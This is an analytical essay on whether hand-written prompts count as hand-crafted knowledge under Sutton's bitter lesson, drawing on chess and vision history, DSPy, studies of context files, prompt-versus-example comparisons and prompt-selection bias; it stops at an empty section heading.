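# Hand-written prompting and the bitter lesson: general method or hand-crafted knowledge?

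## What does the bitter lesson say, and does "simple" mean "scalable"?

The bitter lesson is the thesis that, in the long run, general methods that can use growing amounts of computation outperform methods built on what people know about a particular problem. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton drew this thesis from decades of research on games, speech and vision. Researchers now also invoke it in arguments about language models, often in favour of plain methods such as a hand-written instruction, which seems to fit the lesson because it is simple. But a simple instruction can still consist of things that a person had to find out, so simplicity alone doesn't show that it fits the lesson.

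### Language models and prompts

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the network on a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. They then usually refine it with rounds of reinforcement learning, as *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) describes, using rewards from human feedback or from success on reasoning problems. Fine-tuning means any further training that changes a model's weights for a task or behaviour.

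A prompt is text that someone gives a model as input. It conditions the model's output without changing the weights, and may include an instruction, some background and a few worked examples. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) credits Brown and colleagues with discovering that large models can take on new tasks from such input. Usually a person writes a prompt, reads the output and revises the prompt. A system prompt is written by a developer and precedes every conversation or task. A company might use one to set a model's tone and list the requests it should refuse.

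Researchers often use prompts as baselines, the simpler methods they compare new ones against. If a team fine-tunes a model to refuse dangerous requests, an obvious baseline is the original model with a sentence in its system prompt asking it to refuse them. If that sentence works equally well, the fine-tuning has added little.

### Sutton's argument and his cases

Sutton bases the thesis on four historical observations. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher. In the long run, the gains level off and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way of further progress. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning. Because Sutton accepts that hand-crafted knowledge works at first, showing that it works today is not evidence against his thesis.

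Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Within a single project, the available computation is roughly constant, so using human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve performance. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available. Search can use it to examine more possibilities, and learning can use it to train a system on more data or experience. Sutton considers these the two methods that seem to scale without limit. They are his examples of general methods, which apply across tasks and keep improving as computation grows.

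Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997 the IBM machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Sutton attributes the result to massive, deep search, a "simpler" approach that dismayed researchers who had relied on an understanding of chess. The machine's builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), give a more mixed account in *Deep Blue*. They describe 480 special chips that together examined an average of 126 million positions a second during the longer searches of the match. But the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position, had about 8,000 features, most of which the team created or tuned by hand. Grandmasters also compiled the opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996, and before the rematch the team more than doubled the number of chips but spent most of its time on the evaluation function. We therefore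 can't tell from the match how much computation and chess knowledge each contributed, and Campbell and colleagues credit no single factor.

Later chess programs make the case better. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program given only the rules. It started from random play, trained a neural network on games against itself, and used that network to guide a general-purpose search. Its opponent Stockfish, a leading program of the time, scored positions with handcrafted features. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games, although it examined 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. A more relevant experiment varied the thinking time per move, and AlphaZero's playing strength rose faster with extra time than Stockfish's did. This comes close to directly measuring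 what Sutton cares about, though only over one range of thinking times and with the two programs on different hardware. AlphaZero also needed a lot of computation for training, with 5,000 specialised processors used to generate the games.

The same change came to Go about twenty years after chess. Early programmers put great effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, and Sutton judges that effort irrelevant or worse once others applied search and self-play at scale. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo Zero, which learned from scratch, overtook the original AlphaGo after 36 hours of training. The AlphaGo version that played the champion Lee Sedol had trained for several months, and it ran on 48 specialised processors, while AlphaGo Zero used 4. So the stronger system can be the one that uses less computation during play.

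Sutton's speech recognition example is a competition that DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a hidden sequence of states and estimate the probabilities from recordings. The statistical systems did much more computation and won. Deep learning later used even more computation and relied even less on human knowledge.

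Sutton's last case is computer vision, where researchers once looked for edges, generalised cylinders or SIFT features. SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, is a hand-designed procedure for picking out distinctive points in an image and describing each in a way that survives a change of size. A convolutional neural network instead learns its features from labelled pictures. According to reading notes on *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a SIFT-based method left the right label out of its five best guesses for 25.7% of images in a 2010 test set, compared with 17.0% for the network. The network still had some human knowledge built in, since convolution assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting elsewhere. Sutton mentions this himself, so his position is compatible with building in a little knowledge if it doesn't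 prevent the system from learning the rest. The analogy with SIFT does not by itself settle whether a prompt is the same kind of hand-crafted knowledge.

### Where "simple" came in

In these cases, Sutton judges a method by what happens to it as computation grows, and simplicity has little to do with it. The essay uses "simple" or "simpler" three times. One use describes the search-based approach to chess. The other two are in a warning to researchers not to seek tidy accounts of what minds contain, including their ideas of space, because the world's complexity is endless. Sutton is objecting there to neat ideas that people devise and build into their systems.

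Some later writers emphasise simplicity more than Sutton does. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021), a paper on very large language models, cites him for the claim that "simple architectures" with enough computation, data and parameters surpass more complicated algorithms. The Daily Omnivore's *Bitter Lesson* (2026) says he concluded that time is better invested in "simple scalable solutions", but that phrase is not his, and the same wording appears elsewhere online. By contrast, the summary in *Making Scalable Meta Learning Practical* (2023) refers to algorithms that "scale gracefully with the increased computation budget" without mentioning simplicity.

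The looser reading has some basis, because removing parts sometimes helps a method to scale, but it doesn't follow that a method with few parts will scale. Sutton remarks that human knowledge tends to complicate methods in ways that make them less able to use computation. The Switch Transformer shows how simplification can help. It contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only some of them. Earlier researchers had thought that each piece must go to at least two. Fedus and colleagues sent it to one, which reduced the communication between processors and gave better results for the same computation and time.

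### Four properties in one notation

Let S(c, h, m) be the score that a method reaches on some task. Here c is the compute that the method spends, over and above having the model answer each question once; h is the number of human hours that go into it; and m is the model. With no method at all the score is S(0, 0, m), and the method's gain is

G(m) = S(c, h, m) − S(0, 0, m).

Four words that people often run together then come apart:

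- A method is scalable if S rises as c rises while h and m stay fixed. In practice this holds over some range of c, which a careful author states.
- A method is portable if its gain survives the move to a stronger model m′ with no new compute and no new human work, that is, if G(m′) ≥ G(m).
- A method is cheap if c and h are both small today.
- A method is simple if it has few parts and is easy to describe and try. Simplicity is a property of the description and has no place among the arguments of S.

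Separating c from m is especially important for prompts. The enormous amount of computation used to train a stronger model enters through m, and every method in the comparison uses that same model. If a prompted model scores higher after an upgrade, the unprompted model may have improved just as much.

An invented example shows how the properties diverge; none of its figures comes from an experiment. A hospital wants a language model to sort incoming letters by department. With a bare request the model gets 55% right. One employee spends four hours writing a prompt that explains the hospital's abbreviations and its odd cases, and accuracy rises to 72%. A colleague spends the same four hours labelling old letters with the correct department, then hands them to a prompt optimiser, a program that proposes prompts, tests them against a metric and keeps the best. Suppose that the optimiser's score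 follows

S(c, 4, m) = 55 + 30 / (1 + 100/c),

with c in minutes of processor time.

| Compute c (minutes) | Hand-written prompt | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.0% | 57.7% |
| 100 | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| 1,000 | 72.0% | 82.3% |
| 10,000 | 72.0% | 84.7% |

The curves cross at about 131 minutes, so a team that stopped at 100 minutes would correctly report that the hand-written prompt did better, and a team that continued to 1,000 would correctly report the opposite. *Show Your Work* (Dodge and colleagues, 2019) made the general point that which tuned model one should expect to perform best depends on the budget. In one earlier study that it re-examined, the baselines had received too small a budget. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the estimator behind the curves in *Show Your Work* is biased, which is a reason to distrust their exact values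 but hardly a reason to leave out the budget.

Suppose the hospital now buys a stronger model that gets 80% right with the bare request. Say the employee's prompt raises this to 82%, a gain of 2 points, down from 17, and the text that the optimiser found at 1,000 minutes lowers it to 79%. Neither text transfers well to the new model. The colleague can rerun the optimiser on the same labelled letters, which takes only compute, but the employee has to write a new prompt by hand. Something similar happens with real models. A good prompt for GPT-4o is not necessarily a good one for GPT-5, according to *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), and *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* complains that people must repeat the work whenever the underlying model changes.

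The employee's prompt is simple but not scalable. It is a few paragraphs of text, and it avoids what *Natural Language Processing* (2026) calls "the cost and complexity of training", though it still required four hours of skilled attention. Once the prompt is written, the method has no way to use extra compute. One could sample a hundred answers and take a vote, but then the voting would be what scales, and that would be a different method.

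For a method that is scalable but not simple, the best-measured example comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had a model attempt each problem many times, rewarded the correct attempts, and tracked its success rate R on problems held out from training. With the model and the training data fixed, they found that the rate follows an S-shaped curve in compute C:

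R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. (The hospital formula is this curve with B = 1.) A method that climbs quickly to a low ceiling does better at first but is later overtaken by one with a higher ceiling. For example, when the researchers set the limit on the model's answers at 32,000 tokens (short chunks of text) instead of 14,000, the model improved more slowly at first but reached a higher final level. They present this kind of reversal as an example of the bitter lesson.

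Khatri and colleagues' own recipe, ScaleRL, has eight ingredients, including a schedule that keeps some processors generating answers while others update the weights, higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, and a rule that drops a problem once the model solves it 90% of the time. The recipe is complex, yet its success rate kept rising through a run of 100,000 processor-hours, close to the curve they had fitted to the first half. Its complexity is probably not why it scales. When they removed ingredients one at a time, the ceiling on its success rate barely moved, and the recipe mainly became less efficient. A simpler competitor, LitePPO, had beaten more complex methods on smaller models and compute budgets, but its developers had not studied how it scales, so its advantage could persist or vanish with more compute.

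Ceilings of this kind are hard to observe directly. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) places the plateau far beyond most training budgets and fits a plain logarithmic law to the range before it. Forecasts from either law were highly reliable for mathematics up to about twice the compute used for the fit, and noisier for coding and planning. A team with an ordinary budget can therefore learn which of two methods is improving faster, but much less about where either will level off.

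## Is a hand-written prompt like an expert-designed feature?

Writing a prompt is similar to designing a feature such as SIFT, but a feature limits the information that reaches the rest of the system. A trained model receives a prompt alongside the full input, and it may reinterpret the prompt or use details that the prompt's author overlooked. Whether Sutton's criticism applies to a prompt depends on what each line contributes.

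### How the work is alike and how it differs

*Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) presents prompt writing as the latest of four kinds of engineering in language processing. Early researchers had too few labelled examples, so they used their knowledge of a subject to define useful features of a text, such as each word's part of speech. When neural networks began to learn features, researchers turned to designing the networks. Once they could train one network on raw text and fine-tune it for each task, they concentrated on the training objectives. With prompting, they reword the task to resemble the text prediction the model already does. In this history, researchers moved on to another kind of manual work each time learning replaced the previous one, so it is natural to suspect that learning will replace prompt writing too.

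Prompt writers and feature designers also work in similar ways from day to day. A feature designer looks at the cases a system gets wrong, works out what it is missing and adds a remedy. *Navigating the Landscape of Large Language Models* (2024), citing work by Ye and colleagues, describes a similar process for prompt engineering, in which the writer analyses the model's errors, determines what the prompt lacks or where it misleads, and tries to state the task clearly. In *DSPy* (2023), Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues compare writing prompts by trial and error to setting a classifier's weights by hand, and warn that a prompt may not work for another model, another kind of data or even another input.

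The difference lies in what reaches the learned part of the system. An image classifier built on SIFT receives descriptions of distinctive points instead of the picture. If φ(x) stands for the features of an input x, the classifier estimates the probability of a label y as

P(y | φ(x)).

Two pictures with the same features, φ(x₁) = φ(x₂), must get the same label probabilities, however much data or computation goes into the classifier.

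With a prompt p, the model instead estimates

P(z | p, x),

the probability of an answer z given the prompt and the whole input. Liu and colleagues give the example of a film review followed by "Overall, it was a ___ movie", where the model fills the gap. The words around the gap steer the model, but the review is all still there. Suppose a patient writes to a hospital about parking and mentions chest pain in passing. A capable model might notice this even if its prompt covers only parking and appointments. A classifier whose features counted the names of departments could not.

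Some prompts do restrict what the model sees. *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age* (Atharva Raykar, 2025) describes early coding tools that split a program's files into chunks and pasted retrieved chunks into the prompt. Newer tools let the model run its own searches. The early tools' preselection is closer to SIFT than a written instruction is, because the model can't use a chunk the tool left out.

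A prompt is less forgiving of mistakes than a feature. *Few-Shot Learning for Mental Disorder Detection* (2024) points out that feature engineering, network design and fine-tuning all involve training a model on labelled examples, whereas prompt engineering uses an existing language model directly. A classifier can learn from its examples to give a useless feature little weight. A hand-written prompt gets no such correction, so a bad instruction stays until someone removes it, and until then the only protection is that the model may ignore it.

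### Four kinds of content

A system prompt can contain goals, local facts, instructions on method and patches. Goals state what someone wants, including which mistakes matter most. Local facts are details about particular people or places that the model can't know from its training. Instructions on method describe how to reach the goal. Patches counteract faults that someone has noticed in the model.

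One way to tell them apart is to ask what would make a line out of date. Take the hospital that wants a language model to sort its letters. Its employee's prompt might contain these eight lines, all invented:

| Line | Kind | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assign each letter to the department that should answer it. | Goal | The hospital wants something else |
| 2. If a letter may describe an emergency, prefer a false alarm to a missed case. | Goal | The hospital changes its view of the risks |
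| 3. In our letters, "DC" means the day clinic. | Local fact | Staff change the abbreviation |
| 4. Since March, the eye clinic has answered all letters about diabetic screening. | Local fact | The hospital reassigns the work |
| 5. List the symptoms, then the treatments, and only then choose a department. | Method | A model sorts as well without these steps |
| 6. Read the last paragraph most carefully, because the request is usually there. | Method | A model finds the request unaided |
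| 7. Do NOT make up department names. | Patch | A model stops making them up |
| 8. Reply with the department's name only, and do not apologise. | Goal and patch | The hospital's software accepts longer replies; a model stops apologising |

Some of these classifications depend on facts outside the prompt. Line 6 contains a fact about the hospital's letters, but a program could discover it from the letters. Line 5 counts as method if the employee added it to improve accuracy, but as a goal if an auditor requires a list of symptoms for every decision.

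Omar Khattab, who built the language-model programming framework DSPy, complained about this ambiguity in the AI Engineer conference talk *Engineering AI Systems That Endure the Bitter Lesson*. He said that a prompt mixes the definition of a task with choices that happened to suit one model, and a later reader can't tell them apart. The prompt may also lock in a strategy for solving the task and a format for the answer. He compared this to code that computes a square root by manipulating bits in a way that suits one old machine. On a different machine the code may be slow or wrong, and a reader can't tell from it that the programmer wanted a square root.

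### What computation cannot supply

Goals and local facts escape Sutton's criticism because computation can't determine them without information from outside. Suppose two hospitals use the same model and receive the same letter, word for word, about a "DC appointment". At one hospital DC means the day clinic, at the other the discharge coordinator. Nothing tells the system which hospital it is working for. Let q be the probability that it sends the letter to the day clinic. It is right with probability q at one hospital and at most 1 − q at the other, so its average accuracy on this letter is at most

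(q + (1 − q)) / 2 = 50%.

More computation can change q, but it can't raise this limit. Line 3 removes the limit, as would a few correctly sorted letters from the right hospital. The same applies to line 2. Two hospitals could receive identical letters and disagree about how many false alarms to accept, so someone has to state or show the difference.

Sutton accepts this as far as goals are concerned. In *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what reward a general learning agent would have. Sutton called the reward function "arbitrary" and gave examples. In chess it is winning, and for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts. He considers having a goal the essence of intelligence and criticises language models for lacking one. His methods are for finding ways to reach a goal that is already given.

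Sutton is less sympathetic to writing down local facts. When Patel brought up employees who become useful by learning their clients' preferences and how their company works, Sutton replied that the world is too big for anyone to put all this in beforehand, so an agent has to learn it along the way. On this view, line 3 is a stopgap for a system that doesn't learn on the job. A better system would pick up the meaning of "DC" after a clerk had corrected it a few times. The information would still come from the hospital, but nobody would have to write it down in advance.

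A system that can look around can also find many local facts itself, and stating those facts seems to help little. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents, which are language models that can read files, edit them and run commands. Developers often give such agents a context file that describes a repository (a project's collection of code) and how to work in it. The study used 300 tasks from 11 popular repositories that had no such file, and a new set of 138 tasks built from 12 less-known repositories whose developers had written one. It ran four combinations of agent and model without a context file and with one that the agent had generated. On the new tasks, it also ran them with the developers' own file. An attempt succeeded if all the tests passed.

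Generated files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on the popular repositories and 2% on the others, and both differences could easily be chance. The developers' files raised it by 2.4%, which could also be chance (p = 0.21), but they did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). Context files increased costs by more than 20% on average. The agents followed the instructions in them but gained nothing from overviews of the repository, presumably because they could read the code themselves. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that the repository's general documentation doesn't state, such as unusual conventions.

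This is evidence against repeating facts that the agent can find, but weaker evidence about facts it cannot find. Passing tests is also a narrow measure, because a file could succeed in getting an agent to follow the team's naming rules without changing the score. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) likewise detected no gain in correctness from general style guides and architectural notes in three Python repositories, though it could rule out only gains larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the context did reduce unnecessary runs of the full test suite. For the hospital, line 4 is worth writing if nobody has recorded the decision about the eye clinic, but probably not if the model can look it up in a staff directory.

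### What it could discover by trial

Methods and patches are different because a program can test them. Given a metric and some sorted letters, it can run the model with and without line 5 and compare the scores. It can also count how often the model makes up a department. Lines 5 to 7 record what the employee discovered about sorting letters or about how the model behaves, and Sutton objects to building in such discoveries. He wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". He concedes that human knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but in practice working on one takes time away from the other.

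Raykar applies this to prompts. He describes programmers who keep folders of files for planners, reviewers and testers, with step-by-step logic, capital letters, pleading and even threats. He argues that these files contain assumptions about how the work should go, and are what Sutton would call a method based on human knowledge. Some of the tricks were necessary with weaker models. He now prefers to give the model an objective, some tools and an environment where it can check its work, because developers are using more and more computation to train models to reach goals in such settings. In related engineering guidance, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns against hardcoding complex, brittle logic in system prompts.

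Raykar allows for exceptions. If a model can't yet do a task, he would build the missing structure by hand and make it easy to remove. He would keep hand-made designs more permanently for tasks that need no long sequence of actions or deep thought, such as classification or matching address records. The hospital's letter sorting is such a task, so by his account line 5 might be worth keeping.

He points to coding products, including Claude Code, whose system prompts became shorter. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the products' models and tools changed as well. The context-file experiments are a controlled comparison and offer him some support. Agents followed the instructions, explored and tested more, and cost more to run, but did not succeed significantly more often. Still, the people responsible for a task may want certain steps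 for their own sake. An auditor who requires the list of symptoms would reject a correct answer without it, even from a better model.

### Dividing the work between people and programs

Khattab's solution is for people to specify the task and programs to find the wording. In DSPy, a programmer writes a signature, a short declaration of inputs and outputs such as "question -> answer". The programmer also supplies a few training inputs and a metric, and a program called a compiler then builds the prompts. Khattab and colleagues say a signature describes what a step should do and leaves out how to prompt a specific model to do it.

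In his AI Engineer talk, Khattab related this to the bitter lesson without claiming to speak for Sutton. He argued that search and learning are the right way to develop intelligence, but that someone must still decide what a piece of software should search for and learn. He therefore asks engineers to write definitions in ordinary language, evaluations that measure success, and code that controls things like the flow of private information. "Natural language definitions are not prompts," he said, because they express requirements that engineers can't state any other way. If engineers keep adjusting the wording to get better results, he thinks they should turn the criterion behind the adjustments into an evaluation, which will still apply when the model changes. But he doesn't think evaluations can replace instructions, since learning a task from data is much harder than following a description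 of it.

Other people around DSPy take the same approach. Rivest and Miller, speaking for its community, recommend separating the task from the model and keeping the task description stable. a16z's *How Foundation Models Evolved* reports Khattab's view that people need something between program code and plain English to state their intentions. In the abstract of his university lecture *Principles and Algorithms for Reliable AI Systems*, Khattab adds that as models improve, the difficulty of building such systems lies less in raw capability and more in matters such as specification and reliability. If so, goals and local facts should make up a growing share of useful prompt content as models improve.

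This division fits the four kinds of content well. The hospital would keep lines 1 to 4 as its specification, turn line 7 into a check that the department exists, and use the compiler to test whether anything like line 5 helps. The check would still be useful with a model that rarely makes up names, but the capitalised warning might not be.

DSPy nevertheless moves some of the handcrafted knowledge instead of removing it. Its module for step-by-step reasoning inserts the phrase "Let's think step by step", an instruction on method that people found, rather than the compiler's search. Putting the phrase in a shared library saves programmers from rediscovering it and lets the maintainers replace it once for everyone. Specifying the task isn't always separate from wording the prompt, either. DSPy's compiler expands the names of inputs and outputs into instructions, so a programmer who changes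 "reply" to "polite reply" is both defining the task and choosing words for the model. Someone also still has to write a metric that captures what the users want.

In *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), Drew Breunig discusses the need for a metric as one limit of the bitter lesson. The fields Sutton discussed had objectives that were easy to measure, such as winning at chess or matching speech to a written text. Breunig argues that most organisations struggle to say what they want, and that the targets they set encourage people to game them. They would also have to record the interactions that lead to a good result, or a learning program would have no data on what it could change. At the hospital, it is easy to count correctly sorted letters but hard to measure whether a reply reassures a worried patient. An employee can still write "be reassuring" in a prompt and have colleagues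 judge the replies.

Sutton's essay compares ways of reaching a goal, so it doesn't deal with cases where nobody can yet score the results. In those cases an optimiser has nothing to optimise, and writing the prompt by hand may be the only option. But nobody can tell whether a hand-written prompt for reassuring replies works without judging whether the replies are reassuring, and even colleagues' informal judgements are a rough metric.

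The other limit Breunig describes is the amount of computation required. His example is Stockfish, a chess program that AlphaZero had beaten. According to Breunig, hand-written rules had limited how well Stockfish evaluated positions. Its developers borrowed deep learning techniques from Leela, a program that had learned chess from scratch, and trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's best. With this network and its own efficient search, Stockfish beat Leela and could run on a phone.

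This shows that the largest network isn't always the best choice, but it hardly supports handcrafted knowledge. Stockfish's developers replaced human judgements about positions with learned ones and kept the search, so the improved program relied on both of Sutton's general methods, search and learning. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* distinguishes two readings of his essay. The soft reading is that methods that rely on computation have historically beaten those that rely on human knowledge, and the hard reading is that scale is all one needs. Stockfish counts against only the hard reading. Breunig's practical point still holds for a team that must deliver something this month on a small budget. According to Chroma's *Drew Breunig on the Origins of Context Engineering* (2025), his later view is that the biggest gains often come from better management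 of the model's input, and not from the base model alone. That is also compatible with Sutton's thesis, which is about the long run.

### One interface for every task

Another argument is that prompting itself is a general method. SIFT features work only on images, whereas the same language model can translate, summarise or sort a letter, depending on the text it receives. Liu and colleagues emphasise that one model can solve a great number of tasks given suitable prompts. *A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts this adaptability with older approaches, which often required retraining or extensive fine-tuning for each task.

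This is a real difference from feature engineering, but it concerns the interface and not what people write in it. A programming language is also general, but that doesn't make a payroll program written in it a general method. Similarly, the eight fixed lines about hospital letters are not general in Sutton's sense, since extra compute does not improve them. Liu and colleagues themselves say that there is a "catch", because someone has to find the right prompt for each task. *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says the main obstacle in prompt engineering is that no universal template consistently performs well.

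The argument is more convincing for a bare request such as line 1. Almost anyone can write one for almost any task, and if it works, that is almost entirely because of the model. But the generality then comes from the model's training, and Sutton doubts that even this is a clear case of the bitter lesson. He told Patel that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge.

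## How much human knowledge does a prompt contain, and can it be measured?

One way to measure what a prompt's author has contributed is to estimate how many labelled examples, such as letters already sorted by department, would have the same effect. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) found that, for a model far smaller than today's, a prompt was often worth hundreds of examples. But people often use labelled examples to choose the prompt too, and papers rarely report how many.

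### The value of a prompt in examples

Le Scao and Rush compared two ways of fine-tuning roberta-large, a model with 355 million weights that predicts missing words. The usual way adds a classifier head, a generic new layer that turns the model's internal representation of a text into a choice between classes. Nothing in the head describes the task, so the model must learn it entirely from the examples. The other way uses a prompt with two hand-written parts, a pattern that adds wording and a blank to the text, and a rule that matches words in the blank to classes. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, one pattern put "Based on the previous passage" before the question and a blank after it. "Yes" in the blank counted as true and "no" as false. Training adjusted the model's weights in both cases.

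They trained both versions on 10 examples, then on 15, 20, 32 and so on, up to the full training set. They repeated each size four times for MNLI and for seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, for a total of 1,892 training runs. At each size they recorded the best accuracy any run had reached with that many examples or fewer. This gave two curves per task, one for the prompt and one for the head.

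Let n_H(a) be the number of examples that the version with the head needs to reach accuracy a, and n_P(a) the number that the prompted version needs. If both curves cover the accuracies from a₁ to a₂, the average data advantage of the prompt is

(1 / (a₂ − a₁)) ∫ [n_H(a) − n_P(a)] da, taken from a₁ to a₂.

The average advantage is the area between the curves divided by its height. Suppose the head needs 300 examples to reach 60% and 900 to reach 80%, while the prompt needs 100 and 500. The gap grows from 200 examples to 400, so if the curves are straight lines, the average advantage is 300 examples. The area counts as negative where the head does better.

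The table gives the results for six of the eight tasks. The figures after ± show how much the result varied when the researchers left out one run of each kind.

| Task | Prompt against head | Prompt against meaningless answer words | Meaningless answer words against head | Prompt against head, using average runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither?) | 3,506 ± 536 | 150 ± 252 | 3,355 ± 612 | 4,526 ± 266 |
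| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 752 ± 46 | 299 ± 81 | 453 ± 90 | 1,139 ± 285 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 282 ± 34 | 404 ± 68 | −122 ± 62 | 72 ± 71 |
| CB (a small task similar to MNLI) | 90 ± 2 | 78 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 | 81 ± 2 |
| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 281 ± 137 | – | – | −490 ± 402 |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense in two sentences?) | −424 ± 74 | −354 ± 166 | −70 ± 160 | 447 ± 190 |

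The prompt was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, less than 1% of the nearly 393,000 in the dataset. On CB, which has 250 examples, it was worth only 90. On WiC the prompt did worse than the head, but that result depends on using the best run at each size. Some runs failed badly, and when Le Scao and Rush averaged the runs instead, WiC changed from −424 to +447 and WSC from +281 to −490. The other tasks kept their sign.

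### Where the advantage came from

Le Scao and Rush tested how much the answer words mattered by replacing words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. The model then had to learn from the examples which name stood for which answer. On MNLI, this reduced the prompt's advantage by about 150 examples, which is within the margin of error, so nearly all of the advantage remained. On CB, it removed most of the advantage, probably because there were too few examples to learn the new meanings from.

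The rest of the advantage on MNLI can't be attributed only to what the author put into the pattern, because the prompted version also reused the model's existing ability to predict words, while the head started from scratch. Separating the two effects would require a control with a meaningless pattern, which the study didn't include.

The choice of prompt mattered little. For almost every task, results varied less between patterns than between runs of the same pattern with different random seeds. The exception was BoolQ with few examples, where one pattern did clearly better. Fine-tuning may explain this robustness, since it lets a model adapt to awkward wording.

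The figures don't apply to today's models, because people now usually prompt a model without changing the weights, and they compare a detailed prompt with a bare request that already names the task. But one could still use the method by fine-tuning a current model on more and more examples, plotting its accuracy, and finding how many examples it takes to match the prompted model.

Even then, the result would measure the prompt's value to one model, not how much its author knew. A dozen words can replace thousands of examples if they direct the model to something it learned from its training text, but they would help very little if the model had learned nothing relevant.

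### Hidden selection

Le Scao and Rush's estimate of the advantage also leaves out some labelled data. For the SuperGLUE tasks, they set aside 50 to 500 labelled examples for development and didn't count them as training examples. They also used the best-performing pattern for each task. The result for a model trained on "10 examples" therefore depended on considerably more labelled data.

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) is mainly about this problem. Researchers call a method few-shot if it uses only a handful of labelled examples, and zero-shot if it uses none. But if someone tries many prompts on a large labelled set and keeps the best, the method has used that set, even though the final prompt contains no examples. Perez and colleagues call the few-shot version of this practice "tuned" few-shot learning. They reserve "true" few-shot learning for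 methods that use only the handful of examples for every decision. They suggest that prompts seem to replace many examples partly because people often tune them on many examples.

Perez and colleagues' clearest case is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It had achieved high zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. They noticed from the published code that CLIP's developers had used ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million pictures to tune the prompts and label names. The developers reported a 5% gain from tuning the prompts.

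Perez and colleagues then tested what happens without the extra data. They used nine models with between 82 million and 175 billion weights, and 41 kinds of factual question, such as where someone was born. For each kind they had about 12 candidate prompts and five labelled examples. One way they chose a prompt was cross-validation, which scores the model on each example after showing it the other four. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the prompt that was best on held-out data. They beat a random choice on average, but closed only 20 to 40% of the gap to the best prompt. Cross-validation with the largest model identified the best prompt only 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random guess.

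Extra computation didn't solve the problem. Averaging the scores over more orderings of the same examples soon stopped improving the accuracy of the chosen prompts. Using up to 40 examples, still a small number, didn't consistently help either. So the main obstacle to choosing a prompt was a shortage of labels, which usually come from people. This complicates any comparison between human knowledge and computation, because choosing a prompt with a labelled set relies on the work of whoever labelled it.

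### Why the best of many prompts looks too good

Choosing on labelled data also makes the winner's score misleading. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on the same 100 test items, and every prompt has a true accuracy of exactly 50%. The standard error of each score, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

Some prompts will be lucky and others unlucky. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the largest of 20 is on average about 1.87 standard errors above zero. The best prompt is therefore expected to score about

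50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59%,

which is 9 points too high. A reader who saw only this prompt and its score might think it significantly better than 50%, although the choice has achieved nothing.

The errors are rarely independent, because the prompts share the same items and tend to fail on the same difficult ones. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a ρ of 0.5 reduces it from 9.3 points to 6.6. Using more items also reduces the excess, which would be about 3 points with 1,000 items and independent errors. The simplest remedy is to retest the winner on new items, where its expected score is 50%.

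Real prompts differ in quality, so the winner's score usually reflects both a true improvement and some luck. Statisticians call the lucky part the winner's curse. It also occurs when a program selects the prompt. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied loops where a model rewrote its own instructions and found that final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

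*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends splitting the labelled data into three parts to avoid this. Researchers can use 10 to 20% to explore, reading the errors and rewriting prompts as often as they like. They then compare a fixed set of candidate prompts on another 40 to 60%, and report the winner's score on the remaining, unused 20 to 30%. They may not change the wording after seeing the results of the comparison.

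### Sensitivity to wording and format

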